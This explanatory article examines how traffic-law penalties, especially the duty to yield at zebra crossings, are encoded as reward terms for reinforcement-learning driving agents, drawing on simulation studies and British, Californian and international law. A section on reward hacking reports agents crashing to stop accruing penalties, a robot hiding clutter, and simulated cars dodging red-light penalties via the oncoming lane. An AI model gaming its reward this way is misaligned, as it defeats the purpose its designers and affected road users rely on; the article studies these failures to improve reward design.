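# Traffic-rule penalties as reward terms: encoding a duty to yield in reinforcement-learning agents

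## How a reward teaches an agent to drive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Engineers use this method to train simulated drivers, and can teach them a traffic rule by subtracting reward when they break it. One such rule is the duty to yield, or "give way" in British legal wording, which requires a driver to let another road user go first, by slowing or stopping if necessary.

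*Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) describes a computer model of a zebra crossing in Leeds, where a car drives towards the crossing while a pedestrian walks towards the kerb. The car earns up to 40 points for getting past the crossing, but fewer the longer it takes, so stopping reduces its reward. To make the car yield, the model deducts 30 points, once, if the car enters the last few metres before the crossing while a pedestrian is close by. This deduction and a 40-point penalty for collisions are the only parts of the car's reward that represent traffic law.

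### Agents, policies and episodes

Researchers call the learner an agent. The Leeds model has two, the car and the pedestrian. Time advances in small steps, and at each step the state of the simulated world consists of both agents' positions and speeds, the pedestrian's walking direction, the car's acceleration and the time elapsed. Each agent then chooses an action. The car picks a target acceleration, and the pedestrian picks a walking speed and a change of direction. The simulation calculates the next state and gives each agent its reward for that step.

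A policy maps states to actions, and training changes this mapping. In modern systems the policy is a neural network. The network often receives an observation, which may be partial or noisy, instead of the full state. In the more realistic versions of the Leeds model, for example, the car has only an estimate of the pedestrian's position.

At the start of training, the policy is useless. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the agent has not yet learned which actions bring reward and must explore to find out. Nobody shows the agent the rule or the code behind it, so it learns of a penalty only by incurring it, and it will learn very little from a penalty it hardly ever incurs in training.

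An episode is one run of the simulation. In Leeds, it ends when both agents have reached their goals or have collided. The agent can collect no more rewards or penalties after that, so the choice of what ends an episode acts as a hidden reward or penalty. An agent that crashes while gaining points receives the crash penalty and misses the rewards it would have collected afterwards. If it was losing points at every step, the crash also stops those losses.

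### The return

An agent that chased only the next reward would never brake for anything, since braking pays off later if it pays off at all. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. A number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ (gamma), sets how much less. If the present step is number 1 and the episode ends with step number n, the return is

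$$G = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n$$

where r₁ is the reward at the present step, r₂ the reward at the next, and so on. Since chance plays a part in most simulations, the aim is strictly the highest return on average.

In an invented three-step episode with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a car earns 1 point for moving towards a crossing, loses 3 for driving past a waiting pedestrian, and earns 10 for reaching its destination. Its return is 1 + 0.9 × (−3) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.4. If the car waits for the pedestrian instead, it arrives one step later and earns 1, 0, 0 and 10, for a return of 1 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.29. Without the penalty, driving through would have a return of 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, which is more than waiting. The penalty makes waiting the higher-return choice, and the agent needs no concept of a pedestrian's rights to prefer it.

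The discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode could go on for ever, and it favours getting things done sooner (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to an agent 17 steps away. Murphy's rule of thumb is that an agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives two seconds, which is short for a driver who has to anticipate a crossing. Wang and colleagues used 0.995, or about 200 steps. Even with that value, a reward of 40 points 100 steps away is worth only about 24 now, while a penalty at the next step counts for almost its full amount.

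### Rewards that depend on the past

The standard theory assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. Many traffic rules do not fit this assumption as they stand. For example, two cars may cross the line at a stop sign at the same slow speed, one having stopped two seconds earlier and the other having rolled up without stopping. If the state holds only positions and speeds, both cars are in the same state at the line, so a reward computed from that state cannot penalise only the car that failed to stop.

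The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state. Murphy points out that this is always possible in principle, because the state can be expanded to contain the whole past. In practice, a designer adds the one or two items that matter, such as a marker that records whether the car has stopped. In the Leeds model, for example, the arrival reward shrinks with time, so Wang and colleagues included the current time step in what each agent observes. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a simulated pedestrian whose movements lag behind its decisions, so its state includes the movement still under way.

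Alternatively, the policy can use a neural network that passes information from one step to the next, which helps the agent act on what it saw earlier. But the code that computes the reward still needs its own record of whatever the rule refers to.

### What a driving reward usually contains

Reinforcement learning needs far more driving than anyone could safely do on real roads, so nearly all of this work uses simulators. CARLA is an open-source simulator with photorealistic streets, detailed vehicle physics, and simulated cameras and other sensors. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), also open-source, simulates individual vehicles moving through whole road networks but does not render the driver's view. PufferDrive runs faster by reducing the world to simple objects such as vehicles and lane lines. It trains agents by self-play, in which copies of the same learning agent act as the other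 road users. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used PufferDrive to train one model on 630 years' worth of driving in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor.

Whatever the simulator, the reward is normally a sum of separate terms. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules:

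$$r = r_{\text{safety}} + r_{\text{progress}} + r_{\text{comfort}} + r_{\text{rules}}$$

These four kinds of term are far from equally common. Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, went through about 100 studies that used CARLA and listed the studies under each reward term they employ. The totals for the main terms are these:

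| Reward term | What it does | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Penalises hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or object | 72 |
| Speed control | Rewards keeping to a target speed | 59 |
| Lane deviation | Penalises distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Heading | Rewards pointing along the lane | 31 |
| Goal | Rewards reaching the destination | 26 |
| Steering cost | Penalises abrupt or large steering | 21 |
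| Travel | Rewards progress towards the destination | 14 |
| Infraction | Penalises running red lights, ignoring stop signs and the like | 7 |
| Jerk | Penalises rapid changes in acceleration or steering | 4 |

Delavari and colleagues list ten studies that penalise collisions for every one that penalises infractions. This ratio somewhat understates the attention paid to traffic rules, because speeding and crossing lane markings have their own entries. Yielding has none. The closest term is one study's penalty for letting a pedestrian come inside a safety buffer, which they file under miscellaneous terms. Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same in their own sample, where only one work rewarded compliance with right of way. Most simulated drivers that yield have presumably learned to do so because failing to yield sometimes ends in a crash.

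Some reward terms apply at every step and others only when an event occurs, so their sizes differ. In the Tartu reward, a car gets 0.25 for reaching each waypoint on its route, about every five seconds of driving. Crossing a red light subtracts up to 1 point, once. Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² subtracts up to 0.01 at every tenth-of-a-second step for as long as it lasts. Sisask and colleagues draw the size of most penalties at random for each car, which observes its own values, so that traffic includes both cautious and reckless drivers.

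At the top values, the penalty for running a red light cancels the reward for four waypoints, or about 20 seconds of progress. An emergency stop from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about three and a half seconds and incurs a penalty of 0.35, roughly a third of the penalty for a red light. That last ratio results from two numbers set for different purposes, and nobody chose it as a statement about traffic law.

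The main weakness of adding reward terms together is that enough reward from other terms can outweigh the penalty for breaking any rule. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues criticise plain sums for having no order of priority between safety and progress. Many designers weight each term, but they have to find the weights by hand, with little guidance, and weights that suit one manoeuvre may not suit another. The review includes an example from earlier work by Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road and the agent loses a little reward for every moment it stands still. If the wait is long enough, the accumulated losses exceed the collision penalty, and the best policy is to drive into the obstacle.

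Whether an agent learns to crash rather than wait depends on the sizes of the penalties. The simulated pedestrian in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model* loses 0.02 points per tenth of a second and 120 for being hit by a vehicle, so without discounting it would have to stand at the kerb for ten minutes before the waiting penalty equalled the collision penalty. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, even waiting forever would lose it only 0.02/(1 − 0.995) = 4 points. A designer can therefore rule out the crash-rather-than-wait solution by calculation, at least for a reward as simple as this one.

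### Reward hacking

Driving into an obstacle to stop the clock is an example of reward hacking, which means gaining reward, or avoiding a penalty, in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot whose owner wants a clean house with everything in its place, but whose designer rewards it for reducing visible clutter. The robot can then score well by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cupboards. Reward hacking differs from incompetence, which more training reduces, because the robot is already succeeding by the measure it is trained on, and more training may only make it better at hiding things.

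Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalise the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the agent receives. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. They prove that when the agent may adopt any policy, a proxy that really differs from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant, meaning that it rewards everything equally and so teaches the agent nothing.

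A proxy can still be good despite the theorem, which covers all conceivable policies, including many harmful ones that may be too strange or too hard for training to find. But the theorem does mean that a designer cannot make a penalty safe just by getting it nearly right, and in driving the harmful policies are sometimes easy to find. Some of the Tartu cars ran red lights without a penalty by driving in the oncoming lane, where the simulated stop line did not reach.

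## What the law asks of a driver who must yield

A penalty for failing to yield represents a traffic law, so its designer first needs to know what the law requires. At a zebra crossing, which has black and white stripes but no traffic lights, the designer needs to know whom the driver must yield to, when the duty begins (its onset), what conduct fulfils it (its discharge), and what excuses a driver who fails to yield. British, Californian and international texts differ on these points, and some of their answers are hard to compute.

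### Law, official advice and custom

In Great Britain, the binding rule for zebra crossings is a paragraph of *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* (2016), which consolidated the 1997 zebra-crossing regulations with other rules on signs. A driver must give precedence to a pedestrian who is "on the carriageway within the limits of a Zebra crossing" before any part of the vehicle enters those limits. The carriageway is the part of the road that vehicles use, so a person on the pavement has no precedence under this paragraph, even if they clearly want to cross.

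The Highway Code, the official guide for road users in England, Scotland and Wales, contains both law and advice, and its wording shows which is which. Anyone who breaks a rule containing MUST or MUST NOT commits a criminal offence, according to the Code's *Introduction*. Ignoring a rule that contains only "should" does not by itself lead to prosecution, but lawyers can cite it in court to establish liability. Under Rule 195, in *Using the road (159 to 203)*, drivers MUST give way when a pedestrian has moved onto a zebra crossing and should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross.

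Rule H2 repeats both halves and adds that a driver turning at a junction should give way to anyone crossing or waiting to cross the road the driver is leaving or entering. According to the Highway Code's *Updates*, Rule H2 dates from January 2022, when a revision also reinforced Rule 195's advice about waiting pedestrians. Revising the Code cannot change the regulation, and the binding duty still covers only people on the carriageway.

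The Vienna Convention (*Convention on Road Traffic*, 1968) is a treaty that requires each member state to make its road rules conform to it in substance, so it normally applies to drivers through national law. Article 21 requires drivers to approach a crossing that has no signals "only at a speed low enough not to endanger" pedestrians who are using it or about to use it, and to stop for them if necessary. California's *Vehicle Code section 21950* binds drivers directly and requires them to yield to a pedestrian crossing the road within a marked crosswalk, or within an unmarked one at an intersection.

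Many people seem to believe the law is stricter than it is, though the evidence is thin. V8 Register, a car club's website, reported a survey of 2,000 people from before the 2022 revision. Just 19% knew that drivers had to stop only once a pedestrian had set foot on the crossing, while 46% thought drivers had to stop if a pedestrian was waiting. Custom, meaning what drivers in a given place actually do, may differ from both the law and these beliefs.

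A designer has to choose among these standards because they lead to different driving. A car that drives past someone waiting at the kerb loses reward only if the penalty covers the British advice as well as the binding duty. A car that learns by imitating recorded traffic will pick up the local custom, good or bad.

### Whom the driver must yield to

The British regulation protects every pedestrian on the carriageway within the crossing, and Rule H2 counts wheelchair and mobility scooter users as pedestrians. *Pedestrian crossings (2)* (1968), in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, summarises *McKerrell v Robertson* (1956), a case about a woman with a pram. She had precedence as soon as she lowered the pram onto the crossing, before stepping onto it herself, because the law treated her and the pram as one person. Courts decided this case and the others below under earlier regulations, but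 the 1954 wording on precedence was almost the same as today's, so they are still a useful guide. A simulator that represents each pedestrian as a single point would give this woman precedence too late, by about the length of the pram.

A driver's duty to yield also depends on the layout of the crossing. Where a zebra crossing has a central island, *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* treats the two sides as separate crossings, so a driver does not yet have to yield to a person on the far side of the island. Without an island, someone who has just stepped off the far kerb already has precedence over a car on the near side. The code that computes the reward therefore needs data on whether each crossing has an island. For California, it would also need a map of unmarked crosswalks.

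### When the duty begins

The texts differ most on when the duty to yield begins. The table compares them for a person already on the carriageway, a person stepping onto it and a person waiting to cross. It includes Singapore's *Road Traffic (Pedestrian Crossings) Rules* (1982), under which a driver turning at a junction that has a crossing must stop for anyone who is crossing or starting to cross.

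| Text | On the carriageway | Stepping onto it | Waiting to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* | Must yield | Must yield once the person is on the crossing | No duty |
| The Highway Code, Rules 195 and H2 | Must yield | Must yield once the person has moved onto the crossing | Should yield |
| California Vehicle Code, section 21950 | Must yield | Must yield once the person is crossing within the crosswalk | No duty stated |
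| Singapore Statutes Online, turning drivers only | Must stop | Must stop once the person starts to cross | No duty stated |
| *Convention on Road Traffic*, Article 21 | Must approach slowly enough not to endanger, and stop if necessary | The same | The same, if the person is "about to use" the crossing |

In the four national texts, the binding duty begins roughly at the kerb line, which a simulator can check from the pedestrian's position. Hong Kong's rule is similar. The Hong Kong Transport Department's *Using zebra crossings* says traffic does not have to stop until pedestrians have stepped onto the crossing, so if necessary they can put "a small step" on it to show drivers that they wish to cross.

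If the duty to accord precedence begins only when a pedestrian steps onto the carriageway, a driver who approaches so fast that nobody dares to step off the kerb does not breach it. The advice about waiting pedestrians and the Convention's "about to use" both cover this situation, but they depend on what the pedestrian intends.

In *Regulation of Pedestrian Priority at Pedestrian Crossings in the Vienna Convention* (2002), the International Federation of Pedestrians considered whether the Convention's phrase "about to use it" was clear enough, or whether pedestrians should have to signal that they intend to cross. It argued against requiring a signal because a driver with priority over another vehicle signals only to give up that priority, not to claim it. The federation proposed that drivers should treat anyone who walks towards a crossing, or stands at the edge of the pavement facing it,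 as intending to cross, but the Convention still has the older wording.

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb talking to a friend. The British regulation and the Californian statute do not require drivers to yield to this person. Under the Highway Code, drivers should give way if the person is waiting to cross, but the person's position and speed don't show whether they are. The federation's test would depend on which way the person faces, which is easy to determine in a simulator, but drivers would have to stop for some people who only happened to be looking across the road. The one pedestrian in the Leeds model is always on the way across, so a car trained there gets no practice in distinguishing bystanders from people who want to cross.

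The duty to yield begins whether or not the driver can see the pedestrian. *High Court Defines Drivers' Duties at Crossings* (Commercial Motor, 1955) reports *Gibbons v Kahl*, in which a trolleybus stopped to let three children cross. A driver in the outer lane drove slowly past the bus and knocked down one of them, who was by then 22 feet (6.7 m) into the crossing. The driver could not have seen the children until they had passed the front of the bus. The magistrates acquitted him, but the High Court disagreed on the charge of failing to accord precedence. Lord Goddard held that motorists must stop before a crossing unless they can see that nobody is on it, and that a driver whose view is blocked should assume that somebody is there.

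Reward code that uses the full state of the simulation applies the same strict standard, because it registers a child behind a bus even when the car cannot observe the child. The car can still learn to slow down beside a stationary bus if it meets enough of them in training and some have children behind them. The present regulation also covers this situation with a separate ban on passing the leading vehicle on the approach to a crossing. A simulator can check that rule using only the positions of the two vehicles and the zone where the ban applies.

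### What counts as yielding

A driver can sometimes yield without stopping. In *Wishart v Macdonald* (1962), a driver went over a crossing while a blind pedestrian was on it. The pedestrian was unaware of the car, and the court acquitted the driver. It held that a vehicle need not wait until the pedestrian has finished crossing, and took "precedence" to mean going before, or in front. The driver's duty was to avoid preventing the pedestrian from crossing.

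By the same reasoning, a driver may pass in front of a pedestrian who is still far enough away. Commercial Motor explained in 1955 that a driver commits no offence if they can cross the zebra before the pedestrian reaches the same spot, but commits one if they make the pedestrian slow down or wait. This standard is stricter than the Convention's definition of giving way to other vehicles, which only forbids making other drivers change speed or direction abruptly. The Convention has no equivalent definition for pedestrians.

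The British test is whether the pedestrian would have walked differently without the car. A court has to infer this from witnesses, but a simulator can rerun the episode without the car, keep everything else the same, and compare the pedestrian's two paths. This takes extra computation, but it comes closer to the legal test than any check on the car's position when the pedestrian stepped out.

Other rules limit how the driver may yield. *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* forbids stopping on the crossing unless the driver cannot avoid it or must stop to prevent injury or damage. The Highway Code advises drivers to allow pedestrians plenty of time and not to harass them by revving the engine or edging forward. A simulated car that stops for a pedestrian but then creeps towards them is not following this advice.

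When a pedestrian waves a car on, it is harder to judge whether the driver has met the duty to yield. In *Neal v Bedford* (1965), two pedestrians were on a crossing when one of them waved an approaching car through. A second driver followed, thinking the pedestrians had given up their precedence to the second car too, and hit one of the pedestrians. The court found the second driver guilty and treated the belief as irrelevant. A driver who relies on a gesture therefore bears the risk of misreading it, and one pedestrian's wave may not indicate what another will do.

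If a pedestrian who waves the car on is still on the pavement, the binding British duty to give way has not begun and the driver may go. The advice to give way to people waiting to cross presumably does not apply either, since this person has chosen to let the car pass. In a simulator without gestures, a pedestrian who is letting the car go looks the same as one who is afraid to step out.

### What excuses a driver

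In *Leicester v Pearson* (1952), a British court held that drivers only had to use reasonable endeavours to give pedestrians precedence, and that a driver who was not negligent had a full defence. Commercial Motor called this a vast loophole, because a selfish driver could always claim that yielding had not been practicable in the haste of the moment. *Gibbons v Kahl* then limited the defence to the most exceptional circumstances. In *Burns v Bidder* (1966), the court allowed the appeal of a driver whose brakes had failed because of a hidden defect. Few designers will need to code this exception, because brakes in simulators do not normally fail.

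Pedestrians who run out too late are a more common problem. *Kozimor v Adey (1962)*, a case summary by the law firm RTA Law, describes a woman who ran onto a crossing when a car travelling at about 25 mph was about 15 yards (13.7 m) away. The driver braked and swerved but still hit her. The judge held that the driver had broken an absolute duty, and that a driver could be sure of avoiding a breach only by approaching slowly enough to stop for any pedestrian, "however unexpected and however foolish". The judge still held the woman 75% responsible and the driver 25%.

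A short calculation shows how little the driver could have done. A car travelling at speed v, with a driver who takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a m/s², needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), with a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², this comes to 21.6 m, or about 8 m more than the driver had. At 18 mph it comes to 13.4 m, just short of the crossing. A simulated car that reacts instantly could have stopped from 25 mph by braking at 4.6 m/s², which is hard but possible. An excuse that is fair to a human driver may therefore be too generous to a simulated one.

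California puts part of the duty on the pedestrian, who may not suddenly leave the kerb and walk or run into the path of a vehicle so close that it is "an immediate hazard". The driver must still exercise due care. The Convention similarly forbids pedestrians to step onto a crossing without taking into account the distance and speed of approaching vehicles.

The designer has to decide whether to build such an excuse into the penalty. Without one, the agent loses points for some events that it could have prevented only by crawling up to every crossing. It may learn to crawl, or to drive at normal speed and accept the occasional penalty. If the designer waives the penalty whenever the car could not have stopped in time, the agent can qualify for the waiver more often by driving faster. In the circumstances of *Kozimor v Adey*, with the same reaction time and braking, a car doing 25 mph would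 escape the penalty, while a car doing 18 mph that failed to stop would not. The excuse works as intended only if the car was approaching at a proper speed, which Article 21 makes part of the duty.

### What a simulator can measure

Reward code can check much of the British regulation from positions in the simulator, including whether a pedestrian is on the carriageway, whether the pedestrian and the vehicle are within the limits of the crossing, and which side of an island each is on. The regulation also requires the pedestrian to have been there before any part of the vehicle entered, so the code has to record who arrived first, much as it records a stop at a stop sign.

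Reward code can determine a pedestrian's intention more easily in simulation than on the road. If the designer has given a simulated pedestrian a destination across the street, the code can look it up and identify who is waiting to cross. The car doesn't have access to the destination and has to infer intention from how the pedestrian stands and moves, so the designer may be penalising it for missing something it could not observe. When engineers test the car on real streets, they can't look up a pedestrian's destination either, so they need another way to determine who is waiting.

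Terms such as "due care" and "not to endanger" call for judgement, which somebody has to turn into numbers before a program can apply it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to make traffic law machine-readable. The software that plans the car's path can directly use a rule that fits a mathematical inequality, such as a minimum following distance. Somebody still has to choose that minimum, and the survey describes work by McLachlan and colleagues that brings in legal experts to check that such choices are defensible.

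Article 21 does not give a figure for a safe approach speed around pedestrians. A designer could require the car to be able to stop before the crossing from any point on its approach, or could set a limit of 15 mph near any crossing with people beside it. The stopping requirement allows higher speeds farther from the crossing, but it depends on assumptions about reaction time and tire grip. The fixed limit is simpler, though it does not change on wet roads. Both are reasonable readings of the treaty, and a car trained on one could be penalized under the other.

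## A single penalty for not yielding at a zebra crossing

Wang and colleagues represent the duty to yield by deducting 30 points from a simulated driver's reward at one moment. The reward has only two other terms, so it is fairly easy to work out what the penalty encourages and how that would change if the designer deducted points at every step, ended the episode, stopped the car or rewarded it for yielding.

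### The crossing and the recordings

The site in Leeds has two zebra crossings, each over a single lane, with a refuge island between them. Kalantari and colleagues used two stereo cameras to record road users for a week at each of two places in the city (*Dataset*, 2024). From these recordings, Wang and colleagues selected northbound cars at one of the zebras and eastbound pedestrians, who cross that lane before they reach the island.

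They started with 311 pedestrians and 49,167 vehicles. They kept a pair only if the vehicle and pedestrian were near the crossing together with no other candidates, which left 77 pairs. They then dropped pairs that overlapped for less than six seconds, which left 34. These 34 pairs are the study's whole sample of human behaviour, and none of the drivers had to deal with two pedestrians at once.

### What the driver gains and loses

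The car's reward is the sum of three terms:

$$r_{\text{veh}} = r_{\text{arrive}} + r_{\text{nonyield}} + r_{\text{collision}}$$

When the car passes the crossing, it receives 40 − 0.5t points, where t is the simulated time. A collision subtracts 40 points and ends the episode. The simulation checks for the yielding penalty only once, when the car first comes within 5 m of the crossing. The car loses 30 points if the pedestrian is then within 2 m of the crossing, measured along the road, and within 3 m of the kerb, measured across the road. A car that comes within 5 m before the pedestrian is that close therefore avoids this penalty.

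Suppose a car can pass the crossing at t = 10 by entering the zone while the pedestrian is close, or at t = 16 by holding back. Without discounting, entering earns 40 − 5 − 30 = 5 points and holding back earns 40 − 8 = 32. Holding back would be the worse choice only if it delayed the car by more than 60 units of time.

The pedestrian learns at the same time as the car. It earns 40 − 0.5t for reaching the far side, loses 40 in a collision, and gets one point for each metre of progress across the road. It also loses 0.2 points for every step it spends on the road outside the crossing.

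### Four versions of the model

Wang and colleagues wanted their agents to behave like people, so they trained four versions with different human limits. In the version without limits, both agents know each other's exact position and speed and can change their own speed instantly.

The visual version adds errors to what each agent sees. The errors grow with distance, and the pedestrian's errors are also larger when it isn't looking directly at the car. Each agent combines its noisy observations into a running estimate.

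The motor version limits movement. The pedestrian can change speed only from one footstep to the next, and pays for the effort of walking, with faster walking costing more. The car's acceleration a moves gradually towards the target that its policy chooses:

$$a_t = a_{t-1} + \frac{a_{\text{target}} - a_{t-1}}{w}$$

With w = 5, a driver who suddenly wants to brake at 4 m/s² reaches 0.8 m/s² after one step and 2.7 m/s² after five. The full version has both visual and motor limits.

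As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also trained a model by behavioural cloning, in which it learns to copy recorded actions without any reward. They then compared all five models with the recordings. Their main score, a negative log-likelihood, measures how improbable a model's speeds, distances and other behaviour would be among the real road users, so lower is better.

| Model | Fit score | Average position error | Final position error | Yielding by the car |
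|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.92 | 5.92 m | 11.54 m | In the example shown, stopped only after passing the crossing |
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m | 11.79 m | None |
| Visual limits | 3.28 | 4.60 m | 11.36 m | None |
| Motor limits | 3.19 | 5.61 m | 9.41 m | Yielded, but braked early and sharply |
| Both limits | 2.42 | 2.87 m | 5.41 m | Yielded, braking slightly early |

The full model fits best on every measure. Wang and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same 34 pairs, but when they repeated the comparison with a third of the data held out each time, the ranking stayed the same. Behavioural cloning came last on the main score, though 34 short examples are very few for a method that learns only from examples.

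Fitting the recordings well is different from obeying the law, because in some of them the car went first and a model scores well by doing the same. These drivers did not necessarily break the law, since the pedestrian may still have been on the pavement. Where the driver went first, the full model usually let the pedestrian go first, so it yielded more often than the real drivers did.

### Why two versions never yielded

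All four versions had the same 30-point penalty, but Wang and colleagues saw no yielding in the two versions without motor limits. Pedestrians in these versions could hurry without penalty, and arriving sooner earned them more points. They always crossed before the car, which hardly slowed down.

These cars may not have been ignoring the penalty. If the pedestrian has left before the car reaches the zone, the car has nobody to yield to and incurs no penalty. A car that rarely meets a pedestrian there also gets little practice in avoiding the penalty. Once walking fast reduced the pedestrians' reward, they slowed down and the cars began to yield. The yielding therefore came from changes to the pedestrian's reward and to how both agents could move, while the penalty for not yielding stayed the same.

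By contrast, cars in the version with only motor limits braked earlier and harder than real drivers and stopped farther from the pedestrian. Wang and colleagues suggest that the car may have made overconfident predictions of what the pedestrian would do, and braked to avoid the penalty for not yielding. This is plausible, because a car can avoid a collision by stopping right at the crossing but may have to stop 5 m short to avoid the penalty. The reward also has no term for comfort, so the car loses only time by braking sharply.

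The delay in the car's acceleration could also make it brake early. The delay can't easily explain why the car brakes so sharply, because the full model has the same kind of delay and brakes more gently. However, fitting may have given the two versions different values of w.

Wang and colleagues report no run without the 30-point yielding penalty, so it is unclear how much of the yielding it caused. The cars also lost 40 points for a collision, which might have been enough to make them stop. Retraining the full model without the yielding penalty would measure its effect. Moving the edge of the zone from 5 m to 2 m would also test it, because a car that brakes to avoid the yielding penalty should then brake later.

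The real crossing also complicates the comparison with human drivers because it is raised and acts as a speed bump, so some of the slowing in the recordings may be unrelated to pedestrians. Wang and colleagues tried adding a bump to the simulation, but the simulated drivers either ignored it or stopped in front of it.

### What happens after the car has paid

A one-off penalty stops influencing the car once the car incurs it. Once the car is inside the Leeds zone, it has either lost the 30 points or avoided the penalty, and nothing it does next can change that. Slowing down at that point delays its arrival, so the only remaining reason to let the pedestrian go first is the risk of a collision.

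How much that risk matters follows from the other two terms. Suppose that a car inside the zone can pass the crossing at t = 10, with probability p of hitting the pedestrian, or wait and pass safely at t = 20. Without discounting, going now has an expected reward of

$$35(1 - p) - 40p = 35 - 75p$$

while waiting earns 30 points. Going now is the better choice whenever p is below 5/75, or one in fifteen. Before entering the zone, the same car would also have had the 30-point penalty to consider, and would have waited even if there were no risk of a collision at all.

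The timing of the penalty makes this worse. A British driver 4 m from a zebra crossing has not yet broken the rule and can still brake and comply. In the Leeds model, the car has already received the penalty by then, and stopping at the line would not cancel any of it.

This may matter little for a well-trained car that rarely enters the zone at the wrong moment. It matters more when a pedestrian appears suddenly or the car misjudges the distance, which is when the pedestrian most needs the car to stop.

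### Deducting points at every step

The obvious remedy is to keep deducting points for as long as the car is in the zone and the pedestrian is near. But this encourages the car to rush. A car that crosses a zone of length L at speed v, in a simulation with time steps of length Δt, spends L/(vΔt) steps there. If it loses c points per step, its total loss is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{cL}{v\,\Delta t}$$

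so doubling the speed halves the penalty. At 0.2 points per tenth of a second, crossing a 10 m zone costs 4 points at 5 m/s and only 2 points at 10 m/s. Stopping inside the zone to let the pedestrian pass costs more than either.

The deduction can instead depend on speed. If it is proportional to speed, the total depends only on the distance covered. If it is proportional to the square of speed, driving faster increases the total. The table compares these options for the same 10 m zone, with each per-step deduction set to 0.2 points at 5 m/s. It leaves out the time spent braking and speeding up.

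| Penalty | 10 m/s throughout | 5 m/s throughout | 5 m/s with a three-second stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off, 30 points | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fixed amount per step | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Proportional to speed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Proportional to speed squared | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Only the penalty proportional to the square of speed gives a car already in the zone an incentive to slow down. Even with this penalty, a car that stops for the pedestrian is penalised as much as one that carries on at 5 m/s, so a designer might add a one-off penalty for entering the zone.

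A fixed deduction per step suits some other rules better. For example, the Leeds pedestrian loses 0.2 points for each step it walks on the road outside the crossing. It can stop losing points by getting off the road or onto the crossing, which is what the designer wants.

A written description of a penalty can leave unclear whether it applies once or at every time step. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, for example, the pedestrian loses 3 points whenever a vehicle comes within 3 m without hitting it. Applied once, this is small next to the 120 points for being hit. If the code applied it every tenth of a second, the pedestrian would lose 120 points when a car stopped 2 m away for four seconds to yield, as much as for a collision.

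### Ending the episode

A designer can also end the episode when the agent breaks a rule, so that it loses everything it could still have earned. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built a driving agent on this principle. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and reduce this reward for lesser faults, such as speeding. T is an extra deduction when the episode ends.

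Running a red light, running a stop sign, colliding and leaving the road all end the episode, so the car loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of its route. Red lights and collisions also carry a penalty, T, of one point, while T is 0 for stop signs and everything else. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid driving altogether early in training, when it breaks rules constantly.

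Because future rewards are discounted, the extra one-point penalty matters more than it would against the full 100 points for a route. The training routes are 1 km long, with ten steps per second and γ = 0.99. At 16.4 km/h, its average speed in tests, the agent completes about 0.046% of the route per step, so all its future progress is worth at most 0.046/(1 − 0.99), or about 4.6 points. With 10 m to go, it is worth only 0.9. The extra point therefore adds roughly a fifth to the loss of future progress for most of the route and more than doubles it near the end.

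Ending the episode works better than a fixed penalty when waiting takes a long time. In Leeds, an agent that waited long enough would lose more than the 30-point penalty. A CaRL agent that runs a red light earns nothing afterwards, while one that waits can still earn reward, unless it stands still for more than 90 seconds, which also ends the episode. The reward doesn't deduct points for time spent waiting, so the agent never saves points by ending the episode early.

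The penalty deters the agent only while it still has reward to earn. Jaeger and colleagues found this when training on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, where every episode lasts 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early lost almost no reward if it then collided, so the agents drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers solved this by giving the car 0.4 points for every step it survived, so that 60 of the 100 available points came from lasting the full 15 seconds.

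They also dropped the penalties for red lights and stop signs in nuPlan. Human drivers in the data regularly appear to run both, partly because of labelling errors and partly because people do break these rules.

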